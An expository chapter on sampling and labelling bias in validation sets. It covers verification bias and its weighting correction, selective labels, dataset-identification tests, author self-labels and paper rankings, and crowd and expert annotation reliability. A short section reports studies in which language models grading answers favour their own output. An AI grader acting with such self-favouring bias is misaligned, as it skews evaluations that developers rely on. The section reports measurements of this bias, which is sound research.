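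Medical researchers have twice tried to measure how much a study exaggerates a test's accuracy when it compares known patients with a separate control group. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test that is right for 80% of each group has a ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. One of the two attempts, a 1999 analysis of 218 test evaluations, found that such studies had ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the ratio would make the 80% test look like one that is right for about 87% of each group.

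A second analysis, in 2006, covered 487 studies and estimated a factor of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The exaggeration was severe for a bacterial infection test and much smaller for an alcohol abuse questionnaire. Sampling can also make a test look worse. Studies that recruited patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, had ratios half as high.

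Including case-control studies hardly changes the estimated accuracy of some tests. When *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* left them out, the pooled sensitivity of rapid COVID-19 tests was 76.6% and the specificity 98.5%, much the same as with them. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* likewise found no material change after dropping four studies with separate control groups, though only five studies remained and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%. Both tests had specificities of about 99% without these studies, so healthy controls could have raised specificity only slightly. The likely size of the bias therefore depends on how many borderline cases the test would get wrong.

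### Items that one classifier found

Labelling the papers that an existing classifier accepts finds many relevant ones quickly, but it biases the validation set in that classifier's favour. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant papers. Classifier A finds 600 of them and classifier B finds 800, including 480 of A's. If the validation set consists of A's hits, A's measured recall is 100% (600/600) and B's is 80% (480/600). Their true recalls are 60% and 80%, so the set reverses their order. It also omits all of B's false positives among the papers that A rejected. The Aurora survey set had a milder form of this bias because its papers came from an earlier version of Aurora's queries. Search engine evaluators reduce the bias by pooling the hits of several systems.

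The team can correct the bias by also checking some of the papers that the classifier rejected. Suppose that a classifier accepts 1,000 of 10,000 papers, and the team checks a random 100 from each group:

| | Papers | Checked | Relevant among the checked | Estimated relevant in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 900 |
| Rejected | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |

Among the checked papers, the classifier accepted 90 of the 92 relevant ones, a recall of 98%. But each checked paper in the accepted group stands for 10 papers, and each one in the rejected group stands for 90. With those weights, the estimated recall is 900/1,080, or 83%. The same weights raise the specificity from 98/108 (91%) to 8,820/8,920 (99%).

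The weighting follows from Bayes' rule. Recall is the probability that the classifier accepted a paper, given that the paper is relevant:

recall = P(accepted) × P(relevant | accepted) / [P(accepted) × P(relevant | accepted) + P(rejected) × P(relevant | rejected)]

The classifier's output on the full collection gives the probabilities of acceptance and rejection, here 0.1 and 0.9. The checked samples estimate the other two, 0.90 and 0.02. The result is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.018), or 83% again. The raw figure was wrong because it was calculated from the checked sample without adjusting for the classifier having accepted half the papers there, compared with a tenth of the full collection.

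Doctors call this problem verification bias and the weighting the Begg and Greenes correction. The definitive check for a disease is often costly or invasive, so mostly people who tested positive undergo it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 people screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The raw sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, but the correction lowers it to 57% and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

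### When the weighting fails

The corrected figure can depend on very few items. In the 10,000-paper example, finding 2 relevant papers among 100 rejected ones gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24% to 7.0% for the share of all rejected papers that are relevant. That means between 22 and 634 missed papers, and a recall between 98% and 59%. Checking 1,000 rejected papers and finding 20 relevant ones would narrow the recall range to roughly 76% to 89%.

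The same weights also work for scoring other classifiers on the 200 checked papers, but the comparisons are just as sensitive to individual papers. A classifier that accepts one of the two missed papers gains the equivalent of 90 papers, or about eight points of recall.

Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found among the 40 people who had a biopsy after a normal scan:

| Cancers found after a normal scan | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
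|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening 5,000 people for a disease that 10% of them had. The true probability that a random sick person scored higher on the test than a random healthy one was 0.75. When about 10% of the people underwent the definitive check, and high scorers were more likely to undergo it, the corrected estimate averaged 0.758 over 2,000 repetitions. Single estimates varied widely, with 95% of them between 0.577 and 0.860, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They estimate that such a study is about as precise as one with only 100 people who all undergo the check.

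Published results show the same weakness. A study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer included 435 women, 122 of whom had the definitive examination. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cancers. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed cancer would have reduced the figure to 70%. By contrast, a study of a heart scan found 32 missed cases, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its sensitivity of 65% by only three points.

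A larger sample will not help if the checked items differ from the unchecked ones with the same classifier output. Suppose the team checks the 100 rejected papers with the most promising titles, instead of a random 100, and 20 prove relevant. The weighting would then give an estimate of 1,800 missed papers and a recall of 33%, even though papers with promising titles are not typical of those the classifier rejected.

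The correction assumes that labels are "missing at random". *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* applies the term to cases where the decision to check depends on the test result. The term is misleading because the chance of a check can differ between accepted and rejected items. Among items with the same output, though, it must not depend on the true label. The correction can also account for other recorded facts that influenced which items were checked. For example, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, on breast cancer diagnosis, includes patients' scans and clinical details in the calculation as well as the test result. A team can do the same with papers if it recorded why it chose each one, but it cannot adjust for an unrecorded hunch.

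### Labels that annotators could only confirm

When an item can belong to several categories, each pair of item and category needs its own decision, and annotators may look at only some of the pairs. For example, *Deep Learning Based Multi-Label Text Classification of UNGA Resolutions* (Sovrano, Palmirani and Vitali, 2020) describes a method for matching paragraphs of United Nations resolutions to the Sustainable Development Goals. The method compares the wording of a paragraph with the official description of each goal and proposes any goal whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

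Two legal experts labelled the same 995 paragraphs by confirming or rejecting the goals that one version of the method had proposed, but they could not add others. Sovrano and colleagues explain that this was very fast but produced "many false negatives". If a paragraph supported a goal that the method had not proposed, it was counted as a non-member for that goal, although no expert had checked. The way paragraph-goal pairs were selected for review caused label errors here, so sampling bias and label errors are not always separate problems.

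The procedure also makes the proposing version's recall meaningless. Every goal in the experts' labels is one that this version proposed, so its recall at the threshold used for the proposals is always 100%. If another classifier correctly finds a goal that this version did not propose, that goal counts as a false positive and lowers the other classifier's precision.

Sovrano and colleagues also labelled two smaller sets from scratch, with 121 and 105 paragraphs. Their method clearly beat three simpler methods on these two sets, but its lead was less evident on the experts' sets, where one might expect it to do relatively better.

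That difference may come from the sets' content rather than the labelling procedure. Goal 16 (peace and justice), goal 17 (global partnership) and "no goal" together made up about 88% of the experts' labels, compared with 63% and 64% in the small sets. Labelling the same paragraphs in both ways would separate the two explanations. A safeguard that takes less work is to show the experts a random sample of the goals that the method did not propose, and to weight the answers as above. Audits that recheck only the items a classifier got wrong have a similar gap.

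### Outcomes known only for people who were selected

In the selective labels problem, an earlier decision determines whether anyone can observe the event used as the label. A bank learns whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the example of courts that want to predict whether defendants will commit misconduct if released before trial. The data include outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released.

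When judges' decisions determine which outcomes are observed, the resulting bias resembles verification bias but is harder to correct, because judges may act on information missing from the data. If a judge releases only one of two defendants with identical records because that defendant seems more reliable in person, the released defendant's later behaviour is a poor guide to what the other would have done.

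Suppose a classifier rates 1,000 past defendants as low risk. Judges released 800 of them, and 80 of those released committed misconduct, a rate of 10%. Nobody knows what the 200 detained defendants would have done. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 8% (80/1,000), if none of them would have committed misconduct, to 28% (280/1,000), if all of them would have. Only a further assumption can narrow this range, a situation statisticians call partial identification.

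*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial identification for certain ways of counting errors when a judge sees more than the data contain. To get a single figure, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release (overlap).

Overlap often fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases people find very easy to screen out never get a label. If every judge detains defendants with a certain kind of record, there are no released defendants of that kind to weight more heavily.

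This makes it especially hard to show that a new classifier is better than the judges. Outcomes are known for the people whom both would release, but they don't distinguish the classifier from the judges. There are no outcomes for people whom the classifier would release but the judges detained. In his commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) similarly describes the core difficulty as having evaluation data that come from the decision system one is trying to improve. He welcomes new statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for estimating performance in this situation, which they applied to a real criminal justice setting.

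### Whether a classifier can tell the sets apart

If two datasets were random samples from the same source, nothing about an item would reveal which one it came from. Torralba and Efros tested this by training a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to name the dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this was to be expected, because the datasets had different aims. But when the classifier saw only pictures of cars, cropped from five datasets, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

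Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger and more varied collections of web images. A modern neural network identified which of three collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse the training images. As a control, Liu and He divided one collection at random into three parts, and the network's accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Blurring the images or adding noise lowered its accuracy only moderately, so they concluded that it relied on more than technical traces.

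Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common format leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp, the collection in which that size was most common. When the researchers grouped the real images by content, without using the collections' names, the groups matched the collections with only 47% accuracy.

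They infer that the collections differ far less in content than Liu and He's result suggests. The evidence about image size is strong, but the 47% probably understates the difference in content, because collections can contain the same subjects in different proportions without forming separate groups. A simple classifier trained on the same content features, with the collections' names as labels, reached 67%, though those features may still contain some information about image size.

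A team could use the same test to compare its validation items with a random sample of the items its classifier will meet. High accuracy would show that the two differ, but the team would still have to find out how. A trace of image resizing may not affect the scores, but a difference in text length would matter when classifying texts by Sustainable Development Goal, because keyword systems find more goals in longer texts.

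Torralba and Efros also measured the effect on scores by training car classifiers on each of six datasets and testing them on all six. The classifiers had an average precision of 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros estimated that such a drop could move the winner of the PASCAL competition to near the bottom. Sampling may not be the only cause, because the datasets' makers may also have labelled the same objects differently. Scores do not always fall on other datasets. A classifier trained to recognise people in PASCAL images scored 20.7% on PASCAL and an average of 27.1% elsewhere, because some of the other datasets were easier.

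Torralba and Efros did not try to say which dataset was closest to the visual world. They would have needed a sample of that world for comparison, and that sample would have been another dataset with possible biases. A university library that wants to classify its own papers is in a better position, because it can draw a random sample from its list of those papers.

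## Self-assessment: labels from the people who produced the items

One way to label items is self-assessment, in which the people who produced the items label them. For example, a writer states whether their post was a joke, or a researcher ticks the Sustainable Development Goals that their paper supports.

Self-assessment draws on things that authors know but the item may not show, such as what they meant, how they felt and what the work was for. But authors may gain from a particular answer or interpret the category in their own way, and differences in interpretation are hard to spot if each author labels only their own items. Some authors also never reply, and those who do may be unusual.

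How much these objections matter depends on whether the author has authority over the category, meaning that a sincere answer settles the matter. An author can settle whether a remark was meant as sarcasm, but not whether readers will notice. Someone who reports an email as spam knows that it was unwanted, but may not know whether it was a fraud. Whether a paper advances a public goal depends on how the goal is defined and on what effects the research can have. The Chilean researchers who labelled their own papers knew what they had hoped to achieve, but their intentions are only part of the evidence.

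### Intended and perceived sarcasm

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. Users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to make the same point plainly. A linguist read the explanations and rejected unclear ones. This check and some other filters left 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 of the 3,708 non-sarcastic ones.

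For part of the collection, three crowd workers also judged each tweet, and the majority decided the label:

| | Perceived as sarcastic | Perceived as non-sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Meant as sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Not meant as sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The workers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they labeled sarcastic were not meant that way. Their F1 score against the authors' labels was 61.6%. F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as correct, so a classifier that identified every author's intention would also score only 61.6% against the workers' labels.

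Cohen's kappa for this table is about 0.51, higher than the agreement between any two workers (0.36 to 0.39). Some of the workers' disagreement was therefore probably individual error, which the majority vote reduced.

Many older collections treat a hashtag such as #sarcasm as the writer's own label. Oprea and Magdy found that annotators who judged 831 tagged tweets with the tags removed called 58% of them non-sarcastic. A writer may add the tag because the words alone are ambiguous, or may be writing about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" None of the tweets in iSarcasm had such a tag, so a collection of tagged tweets may miss much of the sarcasm that people ordinarily write.

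Classifiers scored far lower on iSarcasm than on older collections. One model's F1 was 87.4% on a hashtag-labelled collection and 36.4% on iSarcasm. Oprea and Magdy take this as evidence that existing models fail to detect sarcasm as authors mean it. But the collections differ in their tweets as well as their labels, and the hashtags in the older collection also came from authors. F1 also depends on the proportion of sarcastic tweets. Calling every tweet sarcastic gives an F1 of about 30% on iSarcasm and 67% on a set that is half sarcastic, as two of the older ones were.

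*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) made a closer comparison by collecting both kinds of label for the same texts. In the study, 188 people wrote replies to imaginary situations, such as a friend giving them a watering can when they own no plants. The writers rated how sarcastic their replies were only after they had finished writing. Four or six outsiders also rated each reply. The writers considered 31% of the 7,040 replies sarcastic, and the outsiders 34%.

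Jang and Frassinelli then trained three language models on each source of labels and scored them on held-out replies with labels from the same source. These are the F1 scores when the models saw only the reply:

| | Authors' labels | Outsiders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67% | 70% |
| RoBERTa | 66% | 70% |
| DeBERTa | 65% | 69% |

The outsiders' labels gave higher scores but almost the same ranking. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that language models resemble outside observers, who have to infer a speaker's intention from the words. The outsiders' labels may also be less noisy, because several people rated each reply.

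The table can't show whether authors' labels are harder to learn from or harder to score well on, because the training labels changed along with the test labels. Models trained on other sarcasm collections avoid this problem, and their scores against the two sources of labels differed by at most two points. But those models scored only 34% to 53%, so they may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

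### Writers' labels for their own emotions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. These people marked which of 27 emotions their own posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Six outsiders also labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five large language models also labelled the posts.

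Agreement with the writers was low. Depending on the emotion, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both the human majority and the models' majority. These are the macro-averaged scores against the writers' labels:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders similar to the writer | 38% | 29% | 32% |
| Outsiders different from the writer | 36% | 24% | 28% |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 40% |

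The models found more of the writers' emotions than outsiders similar to the writers did, with the same precision. On a typical emotion dataset, human annotators supply the reference labels, so a model loses points whenever it correctly names an emotion that they missed. The source of the labels can therefore determine whether a model appears to identify emotions better or worse than people do.

Li and colleagues treat the writers' labels as the gold standard, but some of the disagreement may come from the writers. They chose among 28 options, including both "grief" and "sadness", for posts up to a year old. They were also asked which emotions the post expressed, and writers are better authorities on whether they felt sad than on whether the post conveys it.

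### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know their own papers well but have a strong interest in how others judge those papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in recent years and asked how likely it was to accept theirs. The median answer was 70%, and the actual acceptance rate was 25.8%. The answers could not affect the decisions, so an incentive to mislead reviewers is unlikely to explain most of the gap, although some authors may have feared that their answers would leak.

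Asking authors to rank their papers prevents them from calling every paper excellent. When an author ranked one paper above another and the conference accepted only one of the two, it accepted the lower-ranked paper 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings are not a gold standard and that papers may have no objective order of quality. An inaccurate ranking could still improve on the reviews if the reviews contain a lot of error.

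Weijie Su's isotonic mechanism, which he proposed in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), combines the two:

1. An author ranks their submissions from best to worst.
2. Reviewers score each submission.
3. The mechanism finds the scores closest to the reviewers' scores that follow the author's order.

"Closest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose papers A, B, C and D receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks C above B. The mechanism changes the scores of B and C to 5.5 each and leaves A and D unchanged.

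A false ranking can move points between an author's papers, but it can't raise all their scores because the total stays the same. If the reviewers were right about B and C, an honest ranking would have kept the 7 and the 4. Whether the author prefers those to two scores of 5.5 depends on how they value the scores. If the value of each score to them is the square of the score, the honest ranking is worth 7² + 4² = 65 and the false one is worth 2 × 5.5² = 60.5.

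This is an example of convex utility, in which each extra point is worth more than the one before. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2022) proves that honest ranking is the author's best strategy under this assumption and some others, even when the reviewers make errors.

An author who wants as many acceptances as possible does not have convex utility. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example with three papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, where a paper needs a score of at least 0 to be accepted. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted, but if the author ranks the best paper last, the mechanism averages all three scores to 0 and all three are accepted.

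### How well the rankings predicted reviews and citations

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected rankings from 1,342 authors at another large machine-learning conference. The rankings covered 2,592 of its 6,538 submissions and had no effect on decisions. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, giving authors' top-ranked papers an average of 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. The conference accepted about 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones. But for 42% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one.

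To test the mechanism, the researchers took one random review score per paper, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 23%, from 2.57 to 1.97. Some of that improvement may not come from the authors' knowledge. For example, if two papers are equally good, averaging their scores reduces error whichever one the author prefers. A comparison with randomly shuffled rankings would show how much the authors' knowledge contributes.

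Review scores are themselves opinions, so Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, looked at citations over 16 months. They compared each author's top-ranked paper with the bottom-ranked one, and the paper with the highest review score with the one with the lowest. These are the average citation counts:

| | Accepted: top / bottom | Rejected: top / bottom |
|---|---|---|
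| Authors' rankings | 27.4 / 13.8 | 12.4 / 6.4 |
| Final review scores | 25.6 / 17.6 | 10.0 / 9.2 |

Only the differences for the authors' rankings were statistically significant. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author. The difference was smaller for typical papers. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked top and 6 for those ranked bottom.

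For accepted papers, the rankings' advantage over review scores depends on a single paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it below the same authors' other submissions. If it counts once in each 280-author average, removing it leaves a gap of about 10 citations for the rankings and 11 for the review scores. The evidence for the rankings is better among rejected papers, where authors' rankings predicted citations but review scores barely did.

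The citation results could partly reflect authors promoting their favourite papers. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing self-citations, and the two groups of papers had appeared online at nearly the same time on average. These checks don't rule out talks, social media posts or follow-up work that led others to cite the favourites.

Authors may also rank their papers differently when the ranking affects decisions. In the 2023 survey, 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking in that case. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses critics' concerns that professors might favour papers by students who need a job, or that authors might rank a weak paper above one that seems likely to be accepted anyway. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) adds that authors can try different strategies each year because the conferences recur.

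ICML 2026 was the first of these conferences to use rankings in its review process. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, explain that officials learn roughly how far a paper's adjusted score differs from its review score, but not which is higher. They can ask for another review without knowing whether the authors rate the paper highly. A randomised experiment at the conference was under way in May 2026.

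### Models that grade their own output

Developers often use a language model to grade answers, some of which the same model may have written. A model that favours its own answers shows self-preference. How often it picks them is a poor measure of this bias because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, they may be better. If a model prefers its own answers in 70% of comparisons and independent judges prefer them in 65%, only the five-point difference suggests bias.

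*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) makes this comparison for medical answers and finds that every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models ranked it. Removing the scoring guidelines did not weaken this bias. Telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

Choosing a different model from the same developer may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which models favoured models that were from the same family or behaved similarly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of an answer and the grader's later training both affect self-preference. The outside judges in all these studies can share biases of their own, so the measurements depend on which judges were chosen.

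A model grading its own answers is only partly like a person assessing their own work. A person can remember what they meant by a sentence, but a model grading an old answer in a new session normally has only the text, like any other reader, so it has no special authority on what the answer meant to offset its bias. That bias may also come from a familiar style alone, without any stake in the result. Removing a stake may make a human author more honest, but it would do little about a preference for familiar wording. A developer comparing several models can instead exclude each model and its close relatives from grading that model's answers.

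### Getting better labels from authors

People building a validation set can make more use of what authors know by asking them about facts instead of merit. A researcher can report that a project tested a cheap water filter in three villages, and someone else can decide whether that meets the definition of a contribution to clean water. For sarcasm or emotion, the question should make clear whether it is about what the author meant or felt, or about what the text conveys. Authors also rely less on memory if they are asked soon after writing the text.

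The team should remove any reward for a particular answer, for instance by keeping the labels out of promotion decisions and university rankings, and tell authors so before they answer. These steps won't correct honest overconfidence, as the NeurIPS predictions show. Where the category allows it, asking authors to rank their own items prevents them from rating everything highly, but a ranking does not show whether even the best item belongs to the category.

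For categories that authors cannot judge authoritatively, independent reviewers should check a random sample of the labels, including those of papers that the authors did not place in the category. Weighting the results as for papers that a classifier accepted or rejected then gives a rough estimate of how many relevant papers the authors missed.

The reviewers should also judge some papers by authors who never replied. At ICML 2023, reviewers scored the ranked papers in the experiment slightly higher on average than all submissions (4.66 versus 4.53). Outsiders can't overrule a sincere author about whether sarcasm was intended, but they can check whether the author understood the question, as the linguist did by reading the explanations.

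## Third-party annotation by experts, non-experts and models

Third-party annotators label items that someone else produced. They usually gain nothing from a particular answer, and a small team can apply one definition to thousands of items. But they often lack the author's context, may not know the subject well, and may have only a few seconds or minutes for each item. Their answers also depend on the exact question they are asked.

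### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how its makers labelled them. The makers searched for each class's name and synonyms on several search engines and used that class as the proposed label for the pictures they found. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a description of one class and a grid of pictures, and selected every picture that contained an object of that class. The makers kept the pictures that a large enough majority selected.

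The ImageNet workers only had to confirm or reject one label for a picture, and they didn't know what the other 999 labels were. Someone who doesn't know that ImageNet has 24 classes of terrier has no reason to check which kind of terrier is in the picture. One ImageNet picture shows a stage, but its official label is "acoustic guitar".

To see how much this mattered, Tsipras and colleagues took ten validation pictures from each class. For each picture, they added the guesses of ten classifiers to the official label, which gave about 14 possible labels. New annotators then judged each label separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the pictures, the annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Even for pictures of a single object, they often accepted as many as ten labels between them.

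The researchers then showed annotators the most plausible labels side by side and asked them to choose one for each object. This time they chose far fewer labels. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from several classes, and the official label often did not match what annotators considered the main object.

When two labels fit a picture equally well, the search query decides which one counts as correct. A classifier is marked wrong for giving the other label, but it can score better by learning what sort of pictures a query tends to return. Classifiers predicted the official labels of pictures with several objects better than chance, and Tsipras and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers exploit such quirks. Some classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", overlap so much that none of the classifiers could tell them apart much better than chance.

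### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Without a list of correct answers, a team usually checks its annotators by having two of them label the same items. Here, two annotators have judged whether 100 papers are about clean energy:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A rejects | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 papers, so their observed agreement is 84%. Much of that would happen even if they labelled at random. If each accepted a random 20% of the papers, both would accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and both would reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators achieved:

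κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

If each annotator had accepted half the papers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on how common the category is as well as how careful the annotators are, so comparing kappas from different collections is risky.

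Agreement can be almost perfect when the questions are specific. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models for robots respond to hazards, two experts checked each response for specific details, such as whether it identified the source of the risk and chose an appropriate next action. Their kappas ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. The annotators who labelled papers for all 17 Sustainable Development Goals averaged 0.54, even though a year's work had gone into their guidelines. A question like "does this paper contribute to decent work?" requires much more judgment from the annotator, although the two tasks are too different for question wording to explain the whole gap.

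### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The annotators in the table disagree on 16 papers, so they make at least 16 errors between them, and their average accuracy is at most 92%. Their agreement doesn't set a useful minimum for average accuracy, which would be only 8% if they were both wrong about all 84 papers on which they agree.

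Annotators can agree because they share a mistake. If the definition of goal 1 requires a paper to help reduce poverty, but two annotators both accept any paper that mentions poverty, they can reach a kappa of 1 while wrongly accepting the same papers. To detect the mistake, someone has to compare a few of their labels with the definition.

Agreement also means less if the annotators did not judge independently. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests whether AI systems can pick the better of two options in long tasks. Human reviewers supported the recorded answer in 170 of 172 judgements, but they judged after learning the outcomes. Their agreement is good evidence that the answers fit the outcomes, but much weaker evidence that a person could have chosen correctly beforehand.

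Filtering can also produce agreement. One step in building the same benchmark kept only the questions on which every judge chose the recorded answer, so those judges agree with the recorded answer on 100% of the remaining questions.

### What a majority vote can repair

Majority voting works well against independent slips, as with the nine annotators who each mislabel 25% of items and whose majority is wrong on only 4.9%. But an average error rate hides differences between items. The table shows how often a majority vote is right, depending on how likely each annotator is to get that particular item right:

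| Chance that one annotator is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

If most people get an item wrong, majority voting makes the label worse, and adding annotators makes it worse still. If people are guessing, the majority label is no better than a guess, however many people vote. A validation set that stores only the winning label doesn't distinguish a 25–0 vote from a 13–12 vote.

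### Nine evaluation sets labelled twice

In *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022) tested whether repeating an annotation task produces the same majority votes. They repeated part of an audit by Northcutt and colleagues, who had used an algorithm to find probable label errors in well-known benchmarks. For each item, five Mechanical Turk workers said whether the benchmark's label, the algorithm's label, both or neither fitted. The benchmark's label counted as confirmed if at least three workers chose it alone.

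Wong and colleagues had new workers do the same for nine sets and compared the two rounds of verdicts. They measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle any number of raters. In a smaller pilot, they gave up to 100 items from each set to two panels of five better-qualified workers, who had Mechanical Turk's "masters" status and long records of accepted work.

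| Set | Same verdict in both rounds | Expected by chance | Alpha | Alpha, better-qualified workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (text) | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Amazon (text) | 64.8% | 62.0% | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| IMDB (text) | 59.0% | 55.9% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 82.5% | 71.7% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| QuickDraw (images) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 79.9% | 64.8% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
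| ImageNet (images) | 71.8% | 50.2% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MNIST (images) | 86.0% | 70.4% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 87.2% | 69.3% | 0.58 | 0.76 |

For the three text sets, alpha was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the first panel's verdict on a review was almost no help in predicting the second panel's. Alpha was below 0.6, one of the minimums researchers commonly recommend, for all nine sets.

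The algorithm had picked out the benchmarks' most doubtful items, so these results don't mean that the benchmarks as a whole are this unreliable. The repeat also left out the example pictures that workers had seen in some of the original tasks. Agreement among individual ImageNet workers fell from 0.47 to 0.22, so the changed procedure probably explains some of the mismatch between rounds.

Better-qualified workers raised alpha on every set, although barely on ImageNet, and alpha passed 0.6 on four sets. Part of this gain may come from the procedure, because the two qualified panels worked under the same conditions, while the ordinary panels worked about a year apart with different materials. This difference doesn't affect agreement between individual workers within a single panel, which also rose on all nine sets.

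The Spearman-Brown formula gives an idea of what better workers are worth. If single ratings have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

On the Amazon reviews, *r* was 0.033 for the original workers and 0.305 for the qualified ones. For the average rating to reach 0.6, each review would need about 44 ratings from the original workers, or 4 from the qualified ones. The formula is for averages, and no such formula is known for majority votes. The estimate of 0.033 is also so uncertain that the true value could be zero, in which case no number of ratings would be enough. Wong and colleagues cite a survey of language-processing papers in which 57% of experiments with human evaluation collected three annotations per item.

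### Experts and crowds

Wong and colleagues cite studies from 2008 and 2010 that found the combined labels of a few non-experts to be roughly as good as an expert's. This makes sense for tasks in which most people label most items correctly, but less so for identifying terrier breeds, where an ordinary worker may be guessing between two breeds and more workers would only add guesses.

Crowds also become less useful as classifiers improve. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators judge classifiers' predicted labels for ImageNet images, including those counted as errors. Annotators accepted the best classifiers' labels almost as often as the official ones. Either many of the official labels are no better than the alternatives, or non-experts can't see the difference. Crowd judgments can't distinguish these explanations, so they can't show whether a further gain in accuracy is real progress or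 a better fit to ImageNet's quirks.

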